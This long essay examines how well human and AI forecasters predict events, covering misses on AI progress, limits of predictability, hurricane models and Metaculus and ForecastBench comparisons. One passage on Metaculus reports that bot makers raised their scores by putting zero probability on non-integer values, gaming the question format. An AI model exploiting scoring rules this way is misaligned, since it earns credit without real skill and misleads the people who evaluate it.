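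How badly the 5% forecast failed depends partly on what counts as solving a problem. The Clay Institute recognises a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. If a question requires that recognition, a forecaster who expects a breakthrough this year can still rightly give a probability near zero. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster interviewed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, similarly gave a 2% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a problem by 2027, but 40% by 2030, on a panel question that used the Clay rules. The median forecast for 2030 was about 20% among both the panel's experts and its superforecasters.

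Mayland's forecast was higher than the panel's mainly because of one piece of public information. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or promotion, and thought others might have missed the statement or been put off by the Clay rules. The first solution came about twenty months after Hassabis spoke, though from a different company. Some of the panel may therefore have lacked a useful fact, while others knew it and gave it too little weight, perhaps because of a bias. Averaging their forecasts would not have fixed either problem.

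### How much do these misses prove?

Progress in language models drives all these milestones, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions. If the milestones had been independent, the superforecasters' 2022 probabilities would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of reaching all four, and reaching them would have been almost conclusive evidence that the forecasts were too low. But a single unexpected improvement in the models could have brought all four within reach. If the milestones were as closely linked as possible, the chance of reaching all four could have been as high as 2.3% (about 1 in 43), the lowest of the four probabilities.

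The bias-information-noise model has the same difficulty, because it assumes that questions are independent. This was roughly true of the Good Judgment Project's questions, where the average correlation between forecasts for different events was only 0.12. Satopää and colleagues warn that dependent questions reduce the effective sample size, since each one adds less new information. With only a few independent surprises about AI, the model could not reliably separate a shared bias from bad luck.

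A single miss may be bad luck, but it is still some evidence that the forecasters were poorly calibrated. Suppose you were 80% sure that forecasters were calibrated on AI, and thought that if they weren't, an event they gave a 5% chance really had a 30% chance. If the event happens, your confidence in their calibration should fall to 40%. It should fall less if someone chose the example because the forecast had failed, as Alexander probably did.

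The stronger evidence is that the errors keep going in the same direction. Alexander says top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that people would have forecast well by expecting whatever those leaders promised within six months to arrive in six to 18 months instead.

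AI forecasters made the same mistake as people, so the mistake can't be peculiar to human crowds. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen how fast AI would improve. The AI forecasters may also have absorbed people's assumptions from their writing. The company leaders did relatively well, which suggests that some of the progress was predictable. But they have commercial reasons to promise a lot, and among many different opinions some will be right by chance.

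Other forecasters did expect too much. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. Even they did not foresee how much AI would speed up AI research, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called "very unexpected" in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026. The most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. All of them now expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

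A crowd that gave more weight to people who expected fast progress would have done better on AI in these years. But its organiser would have needed a reason to favour those people before the results were known. Selecting by general forecasting record would have favoured superforecasters, who had the best record overall but were the wrong choice on AI.

### Long horizons and rare events

Past accuracy is even less helpful for events that are decades away or very unlikely, because few such questions resolve in a way that separates good forecasters from bad ones. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the little evidence there is. In 1988 and 1997, people forecast which countries would become declared nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes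 to national borders. The last of these questions resolved in 2022.

Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on the subjects where expertise had given no advantage at short range. This is evidence that long-range political forecasting is possible. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects, in which between 5% and 25% of cases would change over 25 years. They also list serious weaknesses, including small samples, rushed forecasters and a crude measure of expertise.

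They also tested how much the ranking depended on events that could easily have gone the other way. Scoring the forecasts as though Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022 increased the experts' lead, while assuming a nuclear war eliminated it. With so few events, a single different outcome can change which forecasters appear best.

People also tend to underestimate how fast risk builds up over many years, and pooling their long-range forecasts doesn't remove a bias they share. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is 1 − 0.99^T, which is 22% over 25 years and 63% over a century. Someone who averages the yearly figures will say 1% for the whole century, and averaging the answers of many people who do this still gives 1%. Teaching them the formula could help, since a known error in reasoning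 can be corrected without waiting 25 years for results.

Scores can rank a worse forecaster above a better one. Suppose a tournament asks about 38 independent events, each with a 1% chance of happening. There is a 68% chance that none of them happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time beats one who correctly said 1%. Satopää and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem among superforecasters, whose average forecasts became too low in the last ten days or so before a question resolved. They suspect that some superforecasters were rounding small probabilities down to zero to rank first.

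Open Philanthropy notes that past long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that the data needed to check a precise one may be secret, unreliable or no longer collected. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, conclude that standard forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, where feedback is slow and short-term proxies for the long-term questions are hard to find.

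The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to get around this by checking whether people who did well on its early questions had different views about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the results gave no reason to prefer the experts' higher estimates or the superforecasters' lower ones. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

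## How close are the best forecasts to the limit of what can be predicted?

How far AI can surpass the best human panels depends on how close those panels already are to the limit of what can be predicted. If they are well short of it, AI forecasters that match people today may soon do much better. The superforecasters' results hinted that they were near the limit, because their remaining disagreements looked mostly like noise. Studies have also tried to measure how much anyone could predict about sport, films, social media and family life.

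### Where simple methods come close to the best

Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, measured how much prediction markets gain over much cheaper methods. They used more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films. For football, their crudest model gave the home team a 58% chance of winning every game, which was the historical average. A second model also used each team's record over its last 16 games:

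chance of a home win = 0.58 + (home team's win rate − visitors' win rate)/2

If the home team had won 12 of its 16 games and the visitors had won 8, this model gave the home team about a 70% chance of winning.

The researchers then converted every method's forecasts into a predicted margin of victory. The crudest model typically missed the actual margin by 14.5 points, the model with team records by 13.7, the average forecast from an online contest for fans by 13.4, and the betting markets by 13.3. The markets' error was only 3% lower than that of the model with team records, which anyone could work out on paper. The markets' advantage was also tiny in baseball.

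For films, the market was the Hollywood Stock Exchange, where people trade with play money. The comparison model used only the number of screens showing a film and the number of web searches for it in the week before it opened. The market's error was 6% lower than the model's. This means its forecasts of a film's earnings were typically off by a factor of about 1.9, compared with 2.0 for the model and 6.7 for a forecast that every film would earn the average.

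Sports leagues try to keep their teams evenly matched, which could leave little for a clever forecaster to find, so Goel and colleagues looked separately at football games between a winning team and a losing one. The two betting markets still did only slightly better than the model with team records, missing by 13.0 and 13.2 points against the model's 13.5.

A study of social media posts found a similar result with far more data. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 to predict how many times users would share a link, given only facts available before someone posted it. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than giving the average every time, and 1 means they are perfect.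 Their best model reached 0.48. Nearly all of this came from how often people had shared the same user's earlier posts, and information about the link's topic added almost nothing.

Those results alone couldn't show whether the other half of the variation was due to luck or missing information, so the researchers built an artificial network of 7 million users. A post spread through it like a disease, with each new sharer passing it to each neighbour with a fixed probability. The researchers ran 1,000 cascades from each starting point, so any differences between runs with the same start were due to luck. When all posts were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew everything about the start could reach an R² of 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% from post to post, the same forecaster could reach only 0.60, probably because the most contagious posts sometimes spread very widely and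 sometimes don't. Forecasters who had to estimate contagiousness would do even worse.

This is a true limit of predictability, but only for the simulated network, where each decision to share a post is a random draw. Someone who knew real users well might predict some of their decisions.

The most thorough test was the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used data from a study that had followed American children from birth. Researchers received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the child's first nine years, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers released half of the families' outcomes for training models and used the other half to score the predictions.

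Valid entries came from 160 teams. Salganik and colleagues report that the best R² was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and between 0.03 and 0.06 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the same outcome, or a close proxy for it, measured when the child was nine.

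The organisers' attempts to combine entries also brought no substantial gain. On every outcome, the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Because the predictions differed so little, averaging them could remove almost no error. All the teams tended to predict poorly for the same children, especially those whose grades were unusually high or low.

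The next table compares the share of variation that simple and sophisticated methods accounted for. The figures for football and films are calculated from the prediction errors reported by Goel and colleagues.

| Outcome | Simple method | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| Football margin | 11% | 16% |
| Film receipts | 87% | 88% |
| Sharing of Twitter links | Almost 48% | 48% |
| School grades at 15 | Slightly below 19% | 19% |

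Simple methods came close to the best ones in every case, even though films were far more predictable than grades. A small gap between methods is therefore a poor guide to how predictable something is. It means extra effort yielded little extra information, which can happen when simple methods already explain most of the outcome, when the rest is luck, or when every method lacks the same facts.

### Is there room above the best humans?

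Daniel Reeves, one of Goel's co-authors, applied their result to AI in July 2026 in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He was replying to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in which Scott Alexander described AI forecasters closing in on the best human forecasters. Reeves argues that most predictions are about as hard as forecasting next month's weather. A game between two top teams, for example, is close to a coin flip, and no amount of intelligence can do much about that. He expects AI to become only slightly better than people at forecasting, although he thinks it will eventually far surpass them at most other things. In a footnote, he limits the claim to the next couple of years because he accepts that a true superintelligence might be different.

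Alexander answered in August with Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, giving odds of about 70 to 30 that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters. He argues that sport is a bad guide because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to even out the teams, keeping results unpredictable so that people will watch. In football, knowing which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the error by 0.8 points, and switching to a market reduced it by another 0.4. The second gain is half as large as the first, though it looks small as a percentage.

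He also compares Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Sports markets improved on that by about 0.04. On Metaculus, where questions are mostly about geopolitics, the Pro forecasters improved on it by 0.13, about three times as much. Human forecasters have therefore gone well past the limit that the sports results would suggest.

However, part of that 0.13 takes no skill. In the 2025 Metaculus tournament where most yes/no questions resolved "no", always answering 20% would have gained 0.09. If Alexander's questions were similar, only about 0.04 of the gain came from knowledge of particular questions. Football markets gained about 0.03 over always giving the home team 58%, so the two subjects look much more alike on this measure.

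The Good Judgment Project's results give Alexander better support. In its last season, the superforecasters' pooled forecasts removed about 70% of the uncertainty, measured by the Brier score. By the same measure, football markets removed about 13% of the uncertainty about who would win. Some of the superforecasters' advantage came from forecasts made when a question was nearly settled, but geopolitical questions still seem more predictable than football. These results don't show that anyone could predict much of the remaining 30%.

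### Three guesses at the best possible forecaster

Alexander tries to estimate how much better a forecaster could become. He uses a scale on which answering 50% to every question scores −20, an average person scores 0, professional forecasters score about 35 and perfect foresight scores about 100. He then sets three "anchors". Each assumes that the best possible AI will improve on the best people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it.

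The lowest anchor gives the best AI a score of 56, assuming an advance as large as the one from simple models to markets in Goel and colleagues' study. The next anchor uses Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters whose published record implies a score of about 50. If AI beats Samotsvety by as much as Samotsvety beats other professionals, AI would score 65.

Alexander's highest anchor, 85, comes from a comparison with chess. Programs can now beat the best human players even after giving up the equivalent of 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three. Three pawns is about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He treats the gap between Samotsvety and Metaculus's Pros as the forecasting equivalent of that gap.

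To illustrate these scores, he imagines that very good human forecasters have set a market price of 50% for an event that will in fact happen. The best AI would on average give it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on the anchor. These averages understate the gain. Suppose a calibrated AI gives a forecast of 64% on half of the questions the market prices at 50%, and 36% on the other half. Of the events that happen, 64% will have had the higher forecast and 36% the lower one, so the average forecast for them is 54%, even though every forecast differs from the market price by 14 points. The last two columns of the table extend this calculation to the other anchors.

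| Anchor | AI's score | Average forecast if the event happens | Calibrated forecasts with that average | Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple models to markets | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% | 0.23 |
| Professionals to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% | 0.22 |
| People to chess programs | 85 | 62% | 75% or 25% | 0.19 |

The market would score 0.25 on these questions. Even the lowest anchor would be valuable to a trader, and the highest would be a larger improvement than football markets achieve over a coin flip.

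The anchors are weak evidence, as Alexander himself says. He guessed some of the scores with rough arithmetic that relied increasingly on AI, and the scale is stretched in a way that could distort the differences he is measuring. Samotsvety chose which results to publish, and one reviewer thought 40 was a more realistic score for the team than 50. Using 40 lowers the second anchor from 65 to 45, below the score he started from. Alexander adds that the true figure could be completely different if AI is a much larger or smaller advance than earlier ones.

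The chess comparison is also limited because a forecaster needs facts about the world, some of which are secret and some of which don't exist yet. In chess, both players can see the whole board, so a program can win only by reasoning better. Chess may therefore indicate how far the best people fall short of perfect reasoning, but not how much a perfect reasoner could foresee.

Some kinds of questions may be answerable mainly by reasoning. Alexander suggests that one example is whether AI will take most jobs by 2050, because someone who fully understood both AI and economics might already be able to work out the answer. If so, the limit of predictability could be far above human performance on some questions and only slightly above it on others, and a single average would hide this difference.

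### Why a plateau doesn't reveal the limit

More accurate forecasts may be possible even when many people and methods stop at about the same accuracy, because a score shows only the minimum that can be achieved. The 160 teams in the Fragile Families Challenge all worked from the same data, so they would have stopped at a similar level even if the missing facts were easy to find elsewhere. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack important variables, and that it was too early to know which.

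A follow-up study looked for the missing facts. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse at school than the best model predicted. They divide the error into two parts:

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

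Irreducible error is the variation in outcomes among children whose recorded data are identical. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for those children. Irreducible error is fixed only for a particular set of data, because recording something new can distinguish children who had looked the same.

No one could have foreseen some of what the interviewers heard. One girl's father died unexpectedly after the last data had been collected, her mother became depressed, and the girl began to struggle at school. A boy at an online school had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but an actual average of 1.75, because for that one term he worked in the basement, where he played video games.

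Other facts were available but missing from the data. One girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when her home life was chaotic. Another girl, whose mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police, had answered in a survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest answer available, so it put her in the same category as children with much milder problems. The important facts differed from child to child, so the interviewers didn't find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

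Learning error could also have limited the teams' accuracy. They had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from, and the variables could combine in far more ways than there have ever been people. A model might have done better with the same variables and many more children. Only the later events were part of the limit of predictability, but all of these obstacles contributed to the plateau.

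Forecasting panels face the same ambiguity, since their disagreements can't reveal a fact that all their members miss. The similar scores of markets, polls and teams don't resolve it either, because all three depend on what people notice. A plateau is better evidence of a limit when there is a separate reason to expect one. For hurricanes, meteorologists have such a reason in a theory of how quickly small errors grow.

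### How AI overtook hurricane forecasters

The US National Hurricane Center predicts where a storm's center will be up to five days ahead. *Have We Reached the Limits of Predictability for Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasting?* (Landsea and Cangialosi, 2018) reports that the average error of its three-day forecasts for Atlantic storms fell from about 300 nautical miles in 1990 to 100 in 2016. Better satellites and computer models contributed, as did forecasters' regular pooling of tracks from several models. But progress seemed to stall from 2012 to 2016. After adjusting for how difficult each year's storms were to predict, Landsea and Cangialosi, who both worked at the Hurricane Center, found no further improvement in the Atlantic over that period.

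Landsea and Cangialosi compared the errors with a theoretical limit. Small errors in the starting position and the surrounding weather grow over the course of a forecast, and by one estimate they double every 40 hours. At that rate, the error at 12 hours grows 2.8-fold by the third day, which would leave forecasters a little room to improve. If errors instead double every 30 hours, they grow fourfold, and Atlantic forecasters had already reached the limit. Landsea and Cangialosi concluded that forecasters might be near the limit or have already reached it, but warned that five years were too few for a proper statistical test. They also noted that forecasters had already beaten most earlier estimates of the limit.

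At the time, Feifan Zhou and Zoltan Toth used the same data to dispute that the limit was near. NOAA's Global Systems Laboratory describes their 2020 paper in *On the limits of tropical cyclone track prediction*.

AI then improved on the official forecasts. Google DeepMind trained a model on past weather and storms, and its *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. If errors double every 40 hours, gaining a day cuts the error by about a third. Landsea and Cangialosi's projected limits were only slightly below the errors of 2012–16, so a cut that large would probably bring errors below those limits.

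The model beat the official expert forecast in 2025, its first season, according to Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025). It did so again in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) found that by early September it had predicted storms' paths better than the center in both the Atlantic and the Pacific, by up to 30% at five days. The center's forecasters had themselves been using the model in their official forecasts since 2025, according to Meszaros's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026).

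In October 2026, conventional models first forecast that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, which it did. Landsea and Cangialosi had suggested that storms on which models split between very different tracks might be inherently unpredictable. One correct forecast could have been luck, but two seasons of lower average errors are harder to attribute to luck. Lowry (2026) points out in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* that not every AI model has been as successful.

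The hurricane results are a good reason to doubt that a plateau among human methods marks the limit, even when experts have a theory to explain the plateau. They are weaker evidence that AI will outperform human forecasters on geopolitics. Every storm obeys the same physics, decades of detailed measurements are available for training, and each forecast can be checked within days, whereas a question about a war or an election has few close precedents. The results also don't refute Reeves, since he compared most predictions to forecasting the weather a month ahead, and these forecasts extend only five days.

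## Have AI forecasters caught up with the best pooled human forecasts?

By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had roughly matched two groups of proven human forecasters, Metaculus's team of Pros and the panel of superforecasters whose median forecast is the human benchmark on ForecastBench. Questions about politics, business or science have no official forecast like the National Hurricane Center's to compare AI with, but these two groups come close to providing one. AI systems had also taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete against individual people.

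### Ten Pros against ten bots

Metaculus has compared its Pros with bots since the third quarter of 2024. A bot typically combines language models with software that searches the news and merges several forecasts. GreeneiBot2 won the spring 2026 bot tournament. Its maker says it ran several searches in parallel, examined the web pages that would settle each question and combined the forecasts from multiple runs.

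Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions from January to April, such as the average price of American petrol in April and whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1. For comparison, Metaculus gave 99 of the questions, chosen mostly at random, to ten Pros, who had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of the three days, so they may have had slightly fresher news than a Pro who answered early and didn't return.

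For the bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots that ranked highest on the questions the Pros did not answer, so lucky answers to the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. The table shows the bot team's head-to-head score in each season. Negative scores mean the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
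|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

(The last interval is a calculation from the p-value that Wilson reports.)

A score of −20 means roughly that when the Pros gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots gave it 49%. At −1.25, the bots would have given it a little over 59%.

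The early seasons had only yes/no questions, and Wilson and Bash report that numeric and multiple-choice questions arrived in the first quarter of 2025. According to Metaculus, the bot "team" in the fourth quarter of 2024 was a single bot. These changes can't explain the jump between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, because the format had settled by then. Luck is also an unlikely explanation, because the intervals for those two seasons don't overlap.

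The two results from 2026 don't establish whether the Pros were more accurate than the bots or the two teams were equally accurate. If they were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the summer one would arise by chance about 94% of the time. Metaculus warns against reading the spring result as a tie. Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives the Pros a lead of about one point, with a plausible range from a Pro lead of four points to a bot lead of two. If scores keep varying as much as they did in spring, measuring the gap to within two points would take about 300 questions that both teams answer.

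As the bots' average score improved, their probabilities on individual questions also seem to have moved closer to the Pros'. The intervals imply that the standard deviation of the gap between the two teams' scores on a single question fell from about 42 points in the second quarter of 2025 to about 18 in spring 2026.

The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions. If each team were equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would happen only about one time in a hundred. The average scores were close because many of the bots' wins were larger. A team can win most questions without being more accurate. Suppose some events each have a 5% chance of happening, and the Pros say 3% while the bots correctly say 5%. The Pros will win 95% of those questions by about two points each, but lose the rest by about 51 points each, and finish slightly behind on average. Something like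 this may have happened in spring, or the bots may have been lucky with a few surprises.

The bots' results varied with the type of question, though the samples were small. They beat the Pros by 3.5 points on numeric questions but trailed by 2.5 on yes/no questions and 5 on multiple-choice ones. Some of the numeric lead could come from how forecasters enter their answers. A bot can submit a probability curve of almost any shape, whereas a person has to draw one by clicking on a screen. On some questions whose answers had to be whole numbers, bot makers had raised their scores by putting no probability on the values in between. Metaculus changed the format of such questions when it found them.

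Both the models and the software around them seem to have contributed to the bots' progress. Metaculus runs some simple bots that use the same prompt with different models. The best of these came second out of 96 bots in the second quarter of 2025, but only 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as other makers' more elaborate systems overtook it. Metaculus also ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more did better in all eight.

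Individual Pros still had an edge over individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot, and the tenth lost to two. In summer, Wilson reports, four of the ten beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. The exact order means little, since the first and ninth Pros in spring were about five points apart and each had a margin of error of at least six points. But there were far more bots than Pros, so luck alone would usually have put a bot in first place, which makes it significant that four Pros beat every bot in summer.

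### ForecastBench and the superforecaster median

ForecastBench allows a comparison with superforecasters, though a less direct one. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench and gives AI systems 500 questions per round, half dataset questions and half market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from templates and regularly updated records, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people are already forecasting the answers. The institute considers the market questions the better test of human-like skill, because many concern new, one-off events. Dataset questions favour systems that can look up a lot of data and work out how often similar things have happened.

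The human benchmark comes from 39 superforecasters who made one set of forecasts on July 21, 2024. Today's AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. *The copier line* gives the superforecasters' results on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August 2026. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083 on the 0-to-1 scale and the market price scored 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017, where lower is better. For dataset questions, which have no market price, a statistical model estimates the difficulty.

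AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the institute announced that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' on the main leaderboard, which covers both dataset and market questions. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for relevant news, breaks the question into smaller ones, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning. It also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions alone, which the institute called a first for AI.

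"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, would arise by chance 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figures were 14% to 16%, so these systems may well be slightly less accurate than the superforecasters.

The institute warned that its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time, and that the rankings may change as more questions resolve. The margins of error also overlap so much that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

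Good Judgment thought these warnings were too easy to miss. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with a single snapshot of human performance from two years earlier. The people in that snapshot also mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers as news arrives.

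The age of the snapshot matters mainly because it prevents a comparison on the same questions. The difficulty adjustment makes up for this only if beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on both sets of questions. *The copier line* found that it isn't, because forecasters generally do best against the market when the price is near 50%, but correcting for this changed the superforecasters' score by less than 0.001. The small sample is a more serious problem, because those 57 market questions determine half of the main score used as the human benchmark.

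Working alone probably put the superforecasters at some disadvantage. The Good Judgment Project found that teams improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy, although its superforecaster market showed that elite forecasters can keep most of their advantage without a team. The benchmark also limits both the AI systems and the superforecasters to one forecast on each market question, so neither group can update. This may hurt the superforecasters more because they are unusually good at updating.

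Metaculus's comparison avoids these problems, because the Pros answer the same questions as the bots at nearly the same time and can talk to each other. Good Judgment praised the comparison for keeping its human benchmark current, and noted in July that the Pros had led "by a large margin" in every season. The spring results, which Metaculus published in September, no longer showed a large margin. The finding of parity therefore no longer depends on the 2024 snapshot. However, the Pros are not the same people as the superforecasters, so the results don't prove that AI has matched a working superforecaster team.

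In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in February 2026, before AI had caught up, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster who raised another objection, that with so many attempts, some system would eventually beat the benchmark by chance. This is a good reason to discount the lead of any single system at the top of a long leaderboard. Chance is a weaker explanation for why systems from several companies reached about the same level within months. In July, 17 entries were above the superforecasters on the institute's early ranking for dataset questions, though some came from the same company.

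The published scores also can't be compared across dates. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. *The copier line* attributes the fall to the way ForecastBench rescales its scores as the pool of questions gets harder. The rescaling affects everyone's scores on a given date alike, so it can't have put Cassi's system ahead.

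The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which should replace the old benchmark. There seem to be no published results from it yet.

### How much comes from the market price?

On ForecastBench, each market question comes with a recent price from the platform where people trade or forecast on it. An AI system could therefore do well by copying that price, which is a pooled human forecast. Good Judgment points out that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen, and that nobody had checked whether the top systems were doing something similar.

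*The copier line*, by a pseudonymous author, works out what copying would earn. ForecastBench publishes its results as a Brier Index, which equals the percentage that a forecaster would have to put on the right answer every time to get the same Brier score. On market questions in August 2026, the figures were:

| Forecast | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| 50% on every question | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
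| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Most of a good score on these questions can come from the price alone. The basic models would have scored better by repeating the price than they did by trying to improve on it. But they lack the top systems' search tools, so their low score without the price doesn't show how well Cassi's system would do without it.

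Several of the top 30 entries stayed very close to market prices. One anonymous system was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. This doesn't prove that it copied the market, since good forecasters often agree, especially when the answer is nearly certain. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%.

The superforecasters had the price too, and some of their written explanations refer to it. On market questions, then, both they and Cassi's system started from a pooled human forecast and tried to improve it. The superforecasters improved on the price by 4.7 points and Cassi's system by 5.7. This parity means that AI was about as good as a panel of superforecasters at correcting a market, not that it could have done as well if no market had existed.

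No entry was significantly more accurate than the market after *The copier line* corrected for testing 527 entries, and 442 were significantly less accurate. Before the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly more accurate, and chance could easily have produced two such results among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market.

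*The copier line* describes the test as a comparison with the price each entrant had seen, but its scores use the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. This made the test slightly harsher than described, because an entrant could have improved on the price it had seen and still failed.

It argues that the two uncorrected results deserve separate treatment because other people had singled out the superforecasters and Cassi's system weeks earlier. This is a stronger reason to take the superforecasters' result seriously, because they were the benchmark from the beginning and weren't picked for their score. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard, and a system picked that way is likely to have had some luck.

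This is consistent with the institute's finding of parity, but it weakens any claim that AI systems or superforecasters have a proven advantage over a good market. The superforecasters also failed to beat the market after the correction, so an AI system can match them without demonstrably beating the market.

Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system only matched the market, and according to its explanations it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they held at 100% while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. But moving from 92% to 100% on an event that happens improves the Brier score by only 0.006, and the Fed has only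 about eight scheduled rate decisions a year. A few such correct calls are weak evidence of better judgment, particularly when the company reporting them sells the forecasts.

### First and second in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is Metaculus's most popular tournament for people. It runs three times a year with about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Metaculus allows bots to enter but not to win prizes.

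Astral Codex Ten reported that people finished first and second in the spring 2026 Cup and a system from the company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on August 20, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes was first and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. The summer Cup ended in September with AI systems in the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026), the first time an AI had won.

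Luck strongly affects who wins. In spring, with 99 questions, the Pros' margins of error were wider than the gap between first and ninth place. With fifty questions, the margins would be about 40% wider. Astral Codex Ten made the same point about luck when people were still ahead, and concluded from the spring result that people and AI were statistically tied. The September result doesn't show that AI is now better than people either, but AI systems would be unlikely to come third in one Cup and first and second in the next if they were much worse than the best people. Metaculus's next Cup ends on January 1, 2027.

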